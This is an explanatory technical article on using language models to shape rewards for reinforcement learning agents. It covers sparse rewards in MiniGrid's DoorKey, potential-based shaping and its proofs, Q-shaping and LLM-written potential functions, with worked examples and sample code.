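# Using a language model's knowledge of an environment to shape rewards in reinforcement learning

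## Sparse rewards and what a language model can tell a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. This works well when rewards are frequent, but if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may train for a very long time without reaching it and so have nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to the task's own to speed up learning, but somebody has to know which steps deserve a reward. Since 2023, many researchers have tried to get that knowledge from large language models, whose training text contains a great deal about how keys, doors, food and lava behave.

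### One puzzle and the terms that describe it

DoorKey is a puzzle from MiniGrid, a library of two-dimensional grid worlds. A wall with one locked door divides a square map into two rooms. The agent starts in the room with the key and has to pick it up, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square in the other room. Farama's *Door Key*, the official documentation, lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. It marks drop and done as unused. The map comes in four sizes, from 5×5 to 16×16 tiles.

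A state, written s, is the situation at one moment, including where the agent and the objects are, which way the agent faces, and whether the door is locked. The agent sees only a 7×7 window of the map, so strictly it acts on an observation, but much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state. One attempt at the task is an episode, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure. An agent that reaches the goal after a tenth of the allowed steps receives 0.91, and one that reaches it on the last step receives 0.1.

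Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its original value. In DoorKey every r_t is zero except possibly the last. This is a sparse reward, meaning the environment gives it only at rare events, usually when the agent completes the task.

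Many experiments in this field train the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes over it to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, say 20%, in one round.

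### Why exploration fails on larger maps

An untrained policy acts almost at random. To collect a first reward in DoorKey, it has to face the key and pick it up, face the door and toggle it, and then reach the goal, all before time runs out. Each stage takes longer on a bigger map. The 5×5 version has 9 tiles inside its outer wall, the 8×8 version 36 and the 16×16 version 196, and a random walker needs roughly four times as many steps to get twice as far. The chances also multiply across stages. If the agent had a one in two chance of getting through each of the three stages in time, one episode in eight would succeed, but at one in twenty per stage, only one in 8,000 would. Until an episode succeeds, every return is zero, so no action looks better than expected and PPO has nothing to reinforce.

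Measurements roughly fit this picture. *From Actions to Words* (2025) reports a 0% success rate for a purely random agent on Unlock, a shorter MiniGrid task in which the agent only has to open a door. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained PPO on DoorKey without extra rewards, in ten independent runs of 3,000 episodes each. Over the last 100 episodes, the agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on the 5×5 map and 2.3% on the 8×8 map.

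The map size at which learning collapses depends on the set-up, though. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), every method in the comparison learned the one-key 8×8 version quickly, perhaps because the experimenters had tuned PPO on that map. Performance fell with extra keys and larger maps, and at 16×16 with four keys, only one method came close to the best possible return. The 2.3% is therefore specific to one training budget and one set of hyperparameters, and the decline with map size and task length is the more reliable finding.

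One family of remedies gives the agent a bonus for novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version, RND. It trains a neural network f̂ to reproduce the outputs of another network f, which has fixed random weights, on the agent's observations x. The bonus is the remaining error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which shrinks as observations become familiar, so the agent gets a larger bonus in places it has seldom been. Because f is a fixed function of the observation, RND also avoids much of the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for failing to predict what comes next keeps watching a screen of static.

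On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart, PPO averaged 8,152 points with the RND bonus and 2,497 without it. An average human player scores 4,753. Nothing in the method refers to keys or doors, so it transfers easily from game to game but also wastes effort. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors, and the bonus gave too little incentive to do that. The bonus also fades as the second network improves, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists among RND's serious drawbacks.

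On DoorKey, Wang and colleagues tried three weights for the RND bonus. On the 5×5 map, which PPO solves with no bonus, success was 100% with the smallest weight, 0.01, but fell to 14.8% with 0.1 and 4.5% with 0.5. On the 8×8 map, success stayed below 1% with all three weights. A finer search might find a better weight, but the experiment shows that a novelty bonus can easily outweigh the task reward.

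### Common sense as a source of reward

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that people exploring a new game instead try plausible things first. Players assume that keys probably open doors, ladders are for climbing, and snakes may be enemies. The paper cites an experiment in which removing this kind of recognisable meaning from a video game severely impaired people's exploration.

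A language model can supply associations of the same sort. Chopping a tree makes more sense than drinking it, drinking water is better than walking into lava (which ends the episode at once in MiniGrid), and food keeps the agent alive in a survival game. The agent doesn't have to explore to discover these associations, and they can rule out most of what a novelty-seeking agent would otherwise try. In Crafter, a survival game with a list of achievements, Du and colleagues found that agents that pursued novelty alone unlocked fewer than three achievements per episode on average, while an agent with a hard-coded reward for every sensible goal unlocked about nine. Their language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and an omission like that can keep an agent from ever learning the skill.

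Some of this knowledge helps with only one task. "Fetch the key before heading for the green square" is good advice in DoorKey but useless on a map without a door. Knowledge that helps with many tasks in an environment is called background knowledge. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives avoiding walls in a grid world as an example. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists six rules for several MiniGrid tasks. An agent that sees a key or a ball should pick it up or move towards it; it should open doors, head for goals, and never step forward into lava or a wall. These rules are right often enough to be useful, but the one about balls sends the agent on a detour in any task that doesn't involve balls.

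Task-specific advice can be more precise, but each new task needs a new prompt and a new check of the answer. Background knowledge has to be extracted only once, provided it carries over to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does. They collected experience from tasks whose targets were never keys and never purple, used that experience to extract knowledge from a language model, and then trained agents to find keys and purple objects. Agents given the extra rewards generally learned in fewer steps than agents given RND or other exploration bonuses, on both unseen and familiar targets. The advantage extended to visiting two objects in sequence and to picking objects up, although rewards written as code were less stable on these tasks. It also held as maps grew from 20 to 30 tiles across, while the performance of most exploration baselines dropped sharply.

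That is decent evidence of transfer between similar tasks. All of them mainly require finding objects on a grid, and none has a locked door that makes the order of the steps matter, as DoorKey does.

### Turning a state into a caption

A language model that reads only text cannot use a DoorKey observation as it stands. The observation is an array of numbers: for each tile in the window, one for the type of object, one for its colour and one for its state, with 0 for an open door, 1 for a closed one and 2 for a locked one. A caption is a text description of a state or trajectory, produced so that a language model can read it. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced BabyAI-Text, which replaces the array with sentences from fixed templates, and Zhang and colleagues reuse its captioner. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that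 tests language models on games, lists the templates. Applied to a DoorKey view, they would give something like this:

> You see a yellow key 2 steps forward and 1 step left. You see a closed door 3 steps right. You see a wall 4 steps forward.

After the agent picks up the key, the caption would include "You carry a yellow key". A captioner describes a trajectory by joining such captions, with the names of the actions between them.

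The text description can leave out quite a lot. The door template listed in *BALROG* has only the words "open" and "closed", so a locked door would get the same sentence as one that is closed but unlocked, and DoorKey depends on that distinction. The list also has no sentence for lava or for a goal square. This matters little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, because their BabyAI tasks center on keys, balls and boxes. The templates would have to be extended for DoorKey, or the model would receive a description of the right-hand room that omits the goal.

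When no program can read the state directly, a trained captioner can describe it instead, though it makes different kinds of errors. Du and colleagues trained one for Crafter on a mixture of human and synthetic labels. It seldom missed a real achievement, but its captions fairly often matched achievements the agent had not unlocked, so the agent could be rewarded for them anyway. The agent's performance fell but stayed reasonably good.

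More text is not always better either. Wang and colleagues removed the written descriptions of events from both the prompt and the information available to the generated reward function. This made no difference on DoorKey 8×8. On KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid task, success was 86.8% without the descriptions and 55.2% with them. Each condition had only five runs and its own newly generated reward functions, which vary a lot in quality. The result is therefore weak evidence that descriptions do harm, but it does give a reason to test whether they help.

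### Asking before training or during it

Du and colleagues' method, ELLM, queries the language model while the agent trains. At each step, the model receives a caption of the current observation and a list of available actions, then suggests goals. The agent earns a reward when a caption of what it just did resembles one of these goals. The suggestions can suit the agent's current situation, such as chopping a tree when one is in view. But training takes millions of steps, and Zhang and colleagues say such methods typically make millions of model calls too. Storing and reusing answers reduces the number of calls when situations repeat. Du and colleagues did this in a household robot simulator, but they still warn that regularly querying very large models may be too slow and expensive in some environments.

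Zhang and colleagues query the model before training instead. They caption trajectories from a stored dataset and ask the model for a scoring program, preferences between trajectories, or goals. They use the answers to build a function that scores states. The agent receives changes in that score as extra reward, in a form that leaves the best policies unchanged, and it trains without calling the language model. The preparation took about 50 calls for the scoring program, 500 for goals and 2,000 for preferences. With GPT-4, the most expensive of the three cost $90.

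Collecting the stored data also requires interaction with the environment. Zhang and colleagues call their approach "interaction-free" because the queries do not depend on a live training run, but they gathered the dataset by training an RND agent for five million steps, more than the two million after which they compare agents on maps of different sizes. Spread over dozens of tasks, these steps matter little, but for a single task they could cancel the saving. Data from a purely random policy was enough for the MiniGrid tasks, so training an agent to collect it is not always necessary. Such data was less useful for making a wooden pickaxe in Crafter, because random play seldom gets far enough to show the model anything relevant.

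A middle course is to ask the language model once, train the agent briefly, and ask again with the results in the prompt. Wang and colleagues' version uses one to four calls per reward function.

### Test environments and origins

A handful of environments recur throughout this research:

- MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds with doors, keys, boxes and mazes. It now includes BabyAI, whose tasks come as written instructions to find or move objects, and Farama maintains both.
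- Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive.
- NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters, with a new dungeon each time and a single life.
- Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

Reward shaping from language predates large language models. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) paid people to write instructions for short clips of Montezuma's Revenge. They trained a network on 6,870 of these descriptions to predict whether the mix of actions an agent had taken fitted a given instruction, and they turned the prediction into a shaping reward with the policy-preserving form. Across 15 tasks, agents with the language reward completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000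 steps, against 903 without it. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one. People still had to write the training descriptions and an instruction for every task. Researchers began to give that work to large language models in 2023, and the review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this shift through several systems. Kwon and colleagues had a GPT model judge the agent's behaviour directly, which could require frequent calls to the model during training and a text description of everything the agent did. In Language to Rewards, the model fills in the parameters of a ready-made reward. In Text2Reward and Eureka, it writes the reward function as a program, which can then run without further calls to the model.

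## Adding a hint to the reward without changing the task

The simplest way to tell an agent that the key matters is to give it a bonus each time it picks the key up. Bonuses like this have often worked badly. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The extra reward seemed reasonable, but the agent ended up riding in a loop to collect it repeatedly.

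Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward and found a form that avoids them. It starts from a potential function, written φ(s), which scores how promising a state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

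Potential-based shaping gives the agent extra reward for entering a more promising state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

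$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\phi(s_N) - \phi(s_0)$$

For each state s_t in the middle of the episode, the agent gains γᵗφ(s_t) on arriving and loses the same amount on leaving, so only the terms for the first and last states remain in the sum. If the task continues indefinitely, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last state's term, γᴺφ(s_N), goes to zero as N grows. The extra rewards then add up to −φ(s₀), and the return R becomes R − φ(s₀).

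The agent has not yet acted in s₀, so its policy cannot affect φ(s₀). The return from a given starting state therefore falls by the same amount for every policy, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

The argument also works from the middle of an episode. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − φ(s). Because φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in s stays the same.

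Imagine a version of DoorKey in which the agent can put the key down again. Let γ = 0.9, with φ = 0 when the agent has no key and φ = 0.5 when it has one. Picking up the key earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Dropping it on the next step earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which counts for 0.9 of its value because it comes one step later:

$$0.45 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = 0$$

The agent also gains nothing overall by just keeping the key. Each further step with it subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and over an endless episode these penalties, once discounted, exactly cancel the 0.45 that the agent received at the start. The agent has to reach the goal for a net gain.

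With a plain bonus of 0.5 per pickup, the agent can drop the key and pick it up again every second step forever. The discounted total of these bonuses is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.81² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63. The first three pickups give 1.23, which is more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the task. Roughly, if the added reward around some loop has a positive discounted total, one can devise a task in which repeating the loop earns more than finishing. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the original proof depends on an assumption about the environment's transitions, which Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, if the agent could never put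 the key down, it could collect a pickup bonus only once, which would do little damage. But someone has to check this for each environment, which potential-based shaping makes unnecessary.

### Endings and discounts

Real episodes end, so the term γᴺφ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this term can change which policy is best, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. In one of his examples, the agent chooses between one ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the second ending has the higher return for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

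The same thing can easily happen in a grid world. Suppose φ measures closeness to the goal and a lava tile next to the goal has a potential of 0.8. The agent starts at φ = 0, moves to a tile with φ = 0.5, and steps into the lava. It earns extra rewards of 0.45 and 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so dying brings it a total of 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.648. Even if the goal square also keeps a potential of 0.8, reaching it on the eleventh step is worth only about 0.60.

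Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. The last extra reward in the lava example then becomes −0.5, and the total is 0. Grześ points out that skipping the extra reward on the final step instead only moves the problem to the state before. In this example, the total would be 0.45.

Time limits count as endings too. A state where one episode happens to run out of steps needs a potential of zero in that episode, although it keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. In code, the whole rule takes three lines:

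```
phi_next = 0.0 if (terminated or truncated) else phi(next_state)
shaped_reward = reward + gamma * phi_next - phi_current
phi_current = phi_next
```

Some implementations respond to a time-out by adding the agent's own estimate of the future return it has missed. Once the agent has learned from shaped rewards, this estimate already includes −φ(s_N), so φ(s_N) should keep its ordinary value.

The shaping formula must also use the same discount the agent learns with. Grześ notes that the simpler difference φ(s′) − φ(s) loses the guarantee when the task has a discount. In the key example, this difference would make picking up and dropping the key worth 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 each time, or about 0.26 if repeated forever.

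A mismatch in the other direction can do more harm. Suppose the agent learns with γ = 0.99, but the shaping code still uses 0.9. Picking up the key earns 0.45, and carrying it loses 0.05 per step. An agent that carries the key for 30 steps and then enters the goal gets a discounted return of about −0.47, even with the goal reward of 1. An agent that never touches the key gets 0, so the shaping has made ignoring the key the better policy.

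### Potentials that use history or change during training

The cancellation only requires that the number the agent loses on leaving a situation equal the number it gained on arriving, so φ can depend on recent history as well as the current observation. The scoring programs that Zhang and colleagues obtained from language models read up to five past observations and actions. This history is useful in DoorKey, where a door disappears from view when the agent turns round. If the policy receives less information than φ uses, the guarantee still holds, but the agent has to learn from rewards it cannot fully predict.

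The potential can even change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the best policies survive if each state's potential is the one in force when the agent visited it:

$$F = \gamma\phi(s', t') - \phi(s, t)$$

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The code above meets this condition because it stores the earlier value of φ(s). If it recalculated this value after an update, the gain and the loss would no longer match.

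Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with potentials that never stop changing. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, and at each step they gave the new state a random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, agents in both versions learned the 41-step route but took longer than agents without shaping.

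Algorithms that reuse stored experience can instead recalculate all the stored rewards with the newest potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026) do this each time they retrain their potential in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Both terms then come from the same function, so the sum cancels as before.

### Hints about actions

Some hints concern actions, such as "pick up the key when it is in front of you". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials of the form Φ(s, a) in 2003. One version, look-ahead advice, uses the agent's next action a′:

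$$F = \gamma\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$$

This shifts each action's Q-value by −Φ(s, a), which now differs between actions. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it picks the action with the highest value. Otherwise, it can end up with the wrong policy.

Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one instead:

$$F_t = \Phi(s_t, a_t) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\Phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

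On the first step, the second term is zero. If the advice is worth 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the agent gets 0.5 for following it and loses 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.556 one step later, which is exactly 0.5 after discounting. The deduction at each step depends only on what the agent has already done, so the agent can choose its next action by comparing its learned values directly. The code has to withhold the advice on the last step, because otherwise the agent keeps the final bonus.

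Language models often give advice as a plain bonus for certain actions, and it would be convenient to convert any such bonus into a potential automatically. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, in which the agent learns the potential from the bonus as it trains. They argued that the best policies would remain optimal if the potential started at zero, but Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The learned potential soon moves away from zero, by different amounts for different actions, and misleading advice can leave the agent with a worse policy. The original experiments did not expose the problem because they used only good advice, such as "go right or down" on a grid whose goal is at the bottom right.

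Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but with the correction, good advice no longer sped up learning. They recommend a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping, which biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces that bias to zero. In their experiments, it sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still reached the best policy when the advice was bad. The method requires choosing one more setting, since the bias has to last long enough to be useful.

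### A safe potential can still be a bad one

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policies are best, but an agent with limited training may not find them. A potential that increases with distance from the key would satisfy every condition above and still send the agent the wrong way for most of its training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential may lengthen training with their own method.

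The guarantee seems to limit the damage in practice. In a door-opening robot task from Meta-World, Müller and Kudenko learned a potential from preference labels (a model's judgments of which of two states is better) and deliberately made every label wrong. Early in training, the agents tended to do worse than agents with only the sparse reward, but they still learned to open the door. When the researchers learned a reward from the model's real labels and added it directly, without the potential-based form, it interfered with learning good policies on three of the five tasks in their main comparison. The comparison had only five runs per method, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

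The ideal potential is V\*(s), the return an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. With this potential, when actions have predictable results, the shaped reward is zero for every best action and negative for every other. The agent can then judge an action from its immediate reward, without waiting to see whether it leads to the goal. V\* isn't known before training, so the language model should estimate it.

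*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for algorithms that learn Q-values, adding a fixed potential has the same effect as starting with Q-values that are higher by φ(s). Agents trained either way make identical updates throughout, and if they choose actions by comparing Q-values, their behaviour is indistinguishable. A potential is therefore much like a first guess that experience gradually overwrites. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence does not hold if the potential changes during training.

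### Scale and constant shifts

If the potential acts like a starting guess, its effect should depend on the guesses the agent already has, which are its initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025) worked out how in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave agents the ideal potential V\* on a 25×25 grid and varied only the initial Q-values. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly, though their performance took a while to stabilise. Agents that started at 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

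The agent's first update for an action explains this. If all Q-values start at the same number, Q₀, the estimate for an action rises only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. When Q₀ is high, the estimate falls even for good actions, so the agent goes on to try all the others. The agent repeats bad actions when Q₀ is too low, because their estimates rise.

This limits the scale of the potential. Entering the goal from state s earns the goal reward minus φ(s), because the goal's own potential is zero. If Q₀ = 0 and the goal reward is 1, φ(s) must be below 1 for reaching the goal to look better than the initial estimate. It must also be above 0 for other endings to look worse than that estimate. Müller and Kudenko (2026) therefore cap the potential at 0.9.

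The potential needs a lower cap in MiniGrid because the goal reward shrinks with time. An agent that first reaches the goal after 80% of the allowed steps receives only 0.28. If φ = 0.5 for holding the key, that first success earns 0.28 − 0.5 = −0.22. The problem is temporary, because after enough training the agent expects about −0.5 from states with the key and no goal in sight, so −0.22 is better than expected. But first successes are rare on large maps, and the agent wastes some of them if the potential makes them look like failures.

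Adding a constant c to the potential seems as if it should do nothing, since it doesn't change which states score higher. It does change the reward on every ordinary step, by

$$\gamma(\phi(s') + c) - (\phi(s) + c) - \big(\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big) = (\gamma - 1)c$$

With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the reward for each step falls by 0.1. Müller and Kudenko use this effect to add a chosen amount b to every step's reward, by setting c = b / (γ − 1). They choose b to cancel the mismatch between the task's ordinary rewards and the initial Q-values. In a grid world with no reward except at the goal, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when b matched the initial Q-values.

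The shift cannot apply to endings, where the potential must stay at zero, and this can hinder learning. If a task gives a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, a shift of c = −20 cancels the penalty. Moving from a state with a potential near −20 to an ending then adds about 20 to the reward, whether the ending is the goal or a time-out. In Müller and Kudenko's grid world with a per-step penalty, some runs learned very fast while others got stuck around the place where an earlier episode had timed out. The best policy was still the same, but the stuck agents did not find it within their training budget.

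Results with neural networks were more encouraging, though they came from only two simple tasks. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step, the best results came from a shift of b = 1, which exactly cancels that loss. In Cart Pole, where the agent gains 1 point for each step it keeps a pole balanced, shifts of zero or below sped up learning and positive shifts ruined it. A generated potential is therefore worth testing with a few different shifts before concluding that the hint itself is bad.

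Small steps of progress cause a related problem. When the potential is positive, the extra reward is negative if φ rises by less than φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and φ(s) = 0.5, that threshold is about 0.005. A step in a grid world with a few dozen tiles will usually exceed it, but a robot arm's movement of a few millimetres may not, and the agent is then penalized for moving the right way. Müller and Kudenko solve this by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the required improvement no longer depends on how high the potential already is.

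### Q-shaping: putting the hint into the value estimates

Since shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values, one could edit the Q-values instead of the reward. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) does this with a language model. GPT-4o writes code that produces example state-action pairs, each with a Q-value that is positive if the action should help and zero or negative if it should not. Early in training, the method adjusts the agent's value network to match those values and pushes the policy towards the good actions and away from the bad ones. Training then continues on the task's own reward.

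Editing a Q-value can affect behaviour sooner than adding a shaping reward, because the edit can change the agent's next action, while a shaping reward has no effect until the agent has collected it and learned from it. A researcher can therefore see within a few thousand steps whether a hint helps.

Wu also gives a proof that the hints don't affect the final result. The hints enter only at certain points, so the ordinary updates that follow should bring the Q-values to what they would have been without them. But the theorem concerns the best Q-values for the transitions the agent has collected. If a bad hint keeps the agent away from the right action, the data won't contain that action, and the best policy for the data may be a poor one for the task. The proof also relies on a property of exact updates that doesn't hold for neural networks in general. The guarantee for potential-based shaping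 is stronger because it concerns the task itself and doesn't depend on the learning algorithm.

Wu reports that Q-shaping improved on the best of four standard algorithms by an average of 16.87% across 20 control tasks, measured by how soon agents reached 80% of peak performance. However, the procedure starts 20 agents, discards the weaker ten after a short period of exploration, and reports the average of the rest. The standard algorithms had ten runs each and no such selection. An ablation on four Meta-World tasks gives some idea of how much this matters. It lists the number of steps to reach the 80% mark:

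| Version | Close door | Open drawer | Sweep into hole | Close window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints, no selection | failed | failed | failed | 759,999 |
| Hints only | 30,000 | 275,000 | 860,000 | 365,000 |
| Hints and selection | 25,000 | 265,000 | 790,000 | 215,000 |

The hints account for most of the improvement on these tasks. Selection saves a further 4% to 41% of the steps, or about 17% on average, which is about equal to the entire 16.87% advantage over the best standard algorithm. The ablation also turns on the value hints and policy hints together, so part of the benefit may come from teaching the policy directly.

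The larger claim, a 253.80% improvement over reward shaping with language models, is weaker. It averages improvements of 38.68% to 406.04% on the same four tasks, and it compares peak performance rather than sample efficiency. The comparison methods were Text2Reward and Eureka, neither of which uses potential-based rewards. Eureka is designed to revise its reward over several rounds, but Wu limited it to one because the rounds take so long. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Q-shaping beats a potential built from the same hints, and Wiewiora's equivalence gives some reason to expect similar results in simple settings. Q-shaping is also hard to apply in the many DoorKey experiments that use PPO, because PPO normally learns a value for each state but not for each action, so it has no Q-values to edit.

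## Asking the model to write the reward as code

A potential function can be a short program that takes an observation and returns a number, so the most direct way to get one from a language model is to ask for the code. A person can then read the program before training starts.

### How BK-Code works

Zhang and colleagues call their version BK-Code. Its prompt begins with a description of the environment and the constants and variables that the code will need, followed by captioned trajectories from the stored dataset. The prompt names no task, because the code is supposed to capture background knowledge. The procedure then has four steps:

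1. The model writes a Python function, `compute_reward(obs, past_obs, past_actions)`, whose inputs are the current observation and up to five past observations and actions. The function returns a score and a dictionary that breaks the score into parts.
2. If the code crashes, the error log goes back to the model, which gets several chances to fix the problem. If it never succeeds, the procedure stops and keeps the latest version that ran.
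3. The function runs on sampled trajectories. Its scores and dictionaries go into the next prompt, along with captions of the same trajectories and a request to improve the code.
4. The cycle repeats for 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that further rounds could add too much unnecessary or inaccurate code.

The function's score is a potential, despite the function's name, so the agent receives only changes in the score. The researchers kept the name because language models interpret it more easily. The whole procedure cost about $18 with GPT-4.

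The feedback in step 3 can expose mistakes that don't cause a crash. If the dictionary contains `has_key: False` next to the caption "You carry a yellow key", the model can find the error. But this only works for things the captions mention. The model also gets no training results, so it has no information about whether its function helped an agent.

BK-Code needs observations that a short program can read. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their Crafter experiments because the observations there are images.

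### A potential function for DoorKey

The function below is a hand-written example of what a model might return for DoorKey. It is more task-specific than BK-Code's output should be, which makes it easier to check.

```
DOOR, KEY, GOAL = 4, 5, 8      # MiniGrid's object numbers
OPEN = 0                       # state number of an open door

def compute_reward(obs, past_obs, past_actions):
    views = list(past_obs) + [obs]
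    has_key = obs[3, 6, 0] == KEY
    door_open = any(((v[:, :, 0] == DOOR) & (v[:, :, 2] == OPEN)).any()
                    for v in views)
    goal_seen = (obs[:, :, 0] == GOAL).any()
    if goal_seen:
        phi = 0.25
    elif door_open:
        phi = 0.2
    elif has_key:
        phi = 0.1
    else:
        phi = 0.0
    return phi, {"has_key": has_key, "door_open": door_open,
                 "goal_seen": goal_seen}
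```

The constants at the top translate MiniGrid's numbers into names. If the prompt doesn't supply them, the model has to remember or guess them.

`views` joins the current observation to the five before it. For each tile, position 0 holds the object type, 1 the colour and 2 the state.

MiniGrid puts a carried object on the agent's own tile, so `has_key` checks that tile, which is always in column 3 and row 6 of the window, counting from zero.

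`door_open` is true if any of the six views contains an open door. The function has to check both the tile's type and its state, because the state value for an open door, 0, is also used for many other tiles, including empty floor.

`goal_seen` checks whether the goal is in the current view. From the first room, the agent can only see it through the open door.

The `if` lines then give the score for the most advanced stage the agent has reached. With γ = 0.99, picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and opening the door earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.098. The scores stop at 0.25 so that even a fairly late first success earns a positive reward.

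Now suppose the model gets the line for `door_open` wrong. Either of these replacements would run without an error:

```
    # Wrong field: position 1 holds the colour, not the state
    door_open = any(((v[:, :, 0] == DOOR) & (v[:, :, 1] == OPEN)).any()
                    for v in views)

    # Wrong action number: 4 is drop, and toggle is 5
    door_open = has_key and 4 in past_actions
```

When the function reads the wrong field, it treats red doors as open, because 0 is the number for red. DoorKey's door is yellow, so `door_open` is never true, and opening the door earns no reward unless the goal comes into view. In a task with a red door, the function would count the door as open from the start, even if it were locked.

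Because of the wrong action number, the function also rewards an agent for trying to drop the key while facing a wall. MiniGrid ignores the drop action when the tile ahead is occupied, so the agent still holds the key, and the function returns 0.2 as if the door were open.

### Four levels of validity

These examples suggest four separate things to check in generated code.

| Level | Example of a failure in DoorKey | How to find it |
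|---|---|---|
| The code parses | A missing bracket | Load the code in Python |
| It runs on real observations | The code looks up `past_actions[-1]` on the first step, when the list is empty | Run it on stored trajectories, including their first steps |
| It reads the environment correctly | It reads the door's colour as its state | Compare its output with states whose contents are known |
| It ranks states in a way that helps learning | The score falls after the agent has gone through the door | Plot the score along a successful trajectory, then train an agent |

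Code validity covers parsing, running and reading, but a valid function can still rank states poorly. The example function's ranking has a weakness because it keeps a record of the door for only five steps. If an agent walks into the second room and doesn't see the goal, the agent's value soon drops from 0.2 to 0.1, or to 0 if it has put down the key. This seldom matters on a small map, where the goal usually comes into view quickly. On a 16×16 map, the second room can be larger than the agent's window, and the agent then loses reward while it searches in the right place.

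BK-Code retries when the code doesn't parse or run. It relies on the model to detect misread fields and bad rankings from oddities in the sampled scores.

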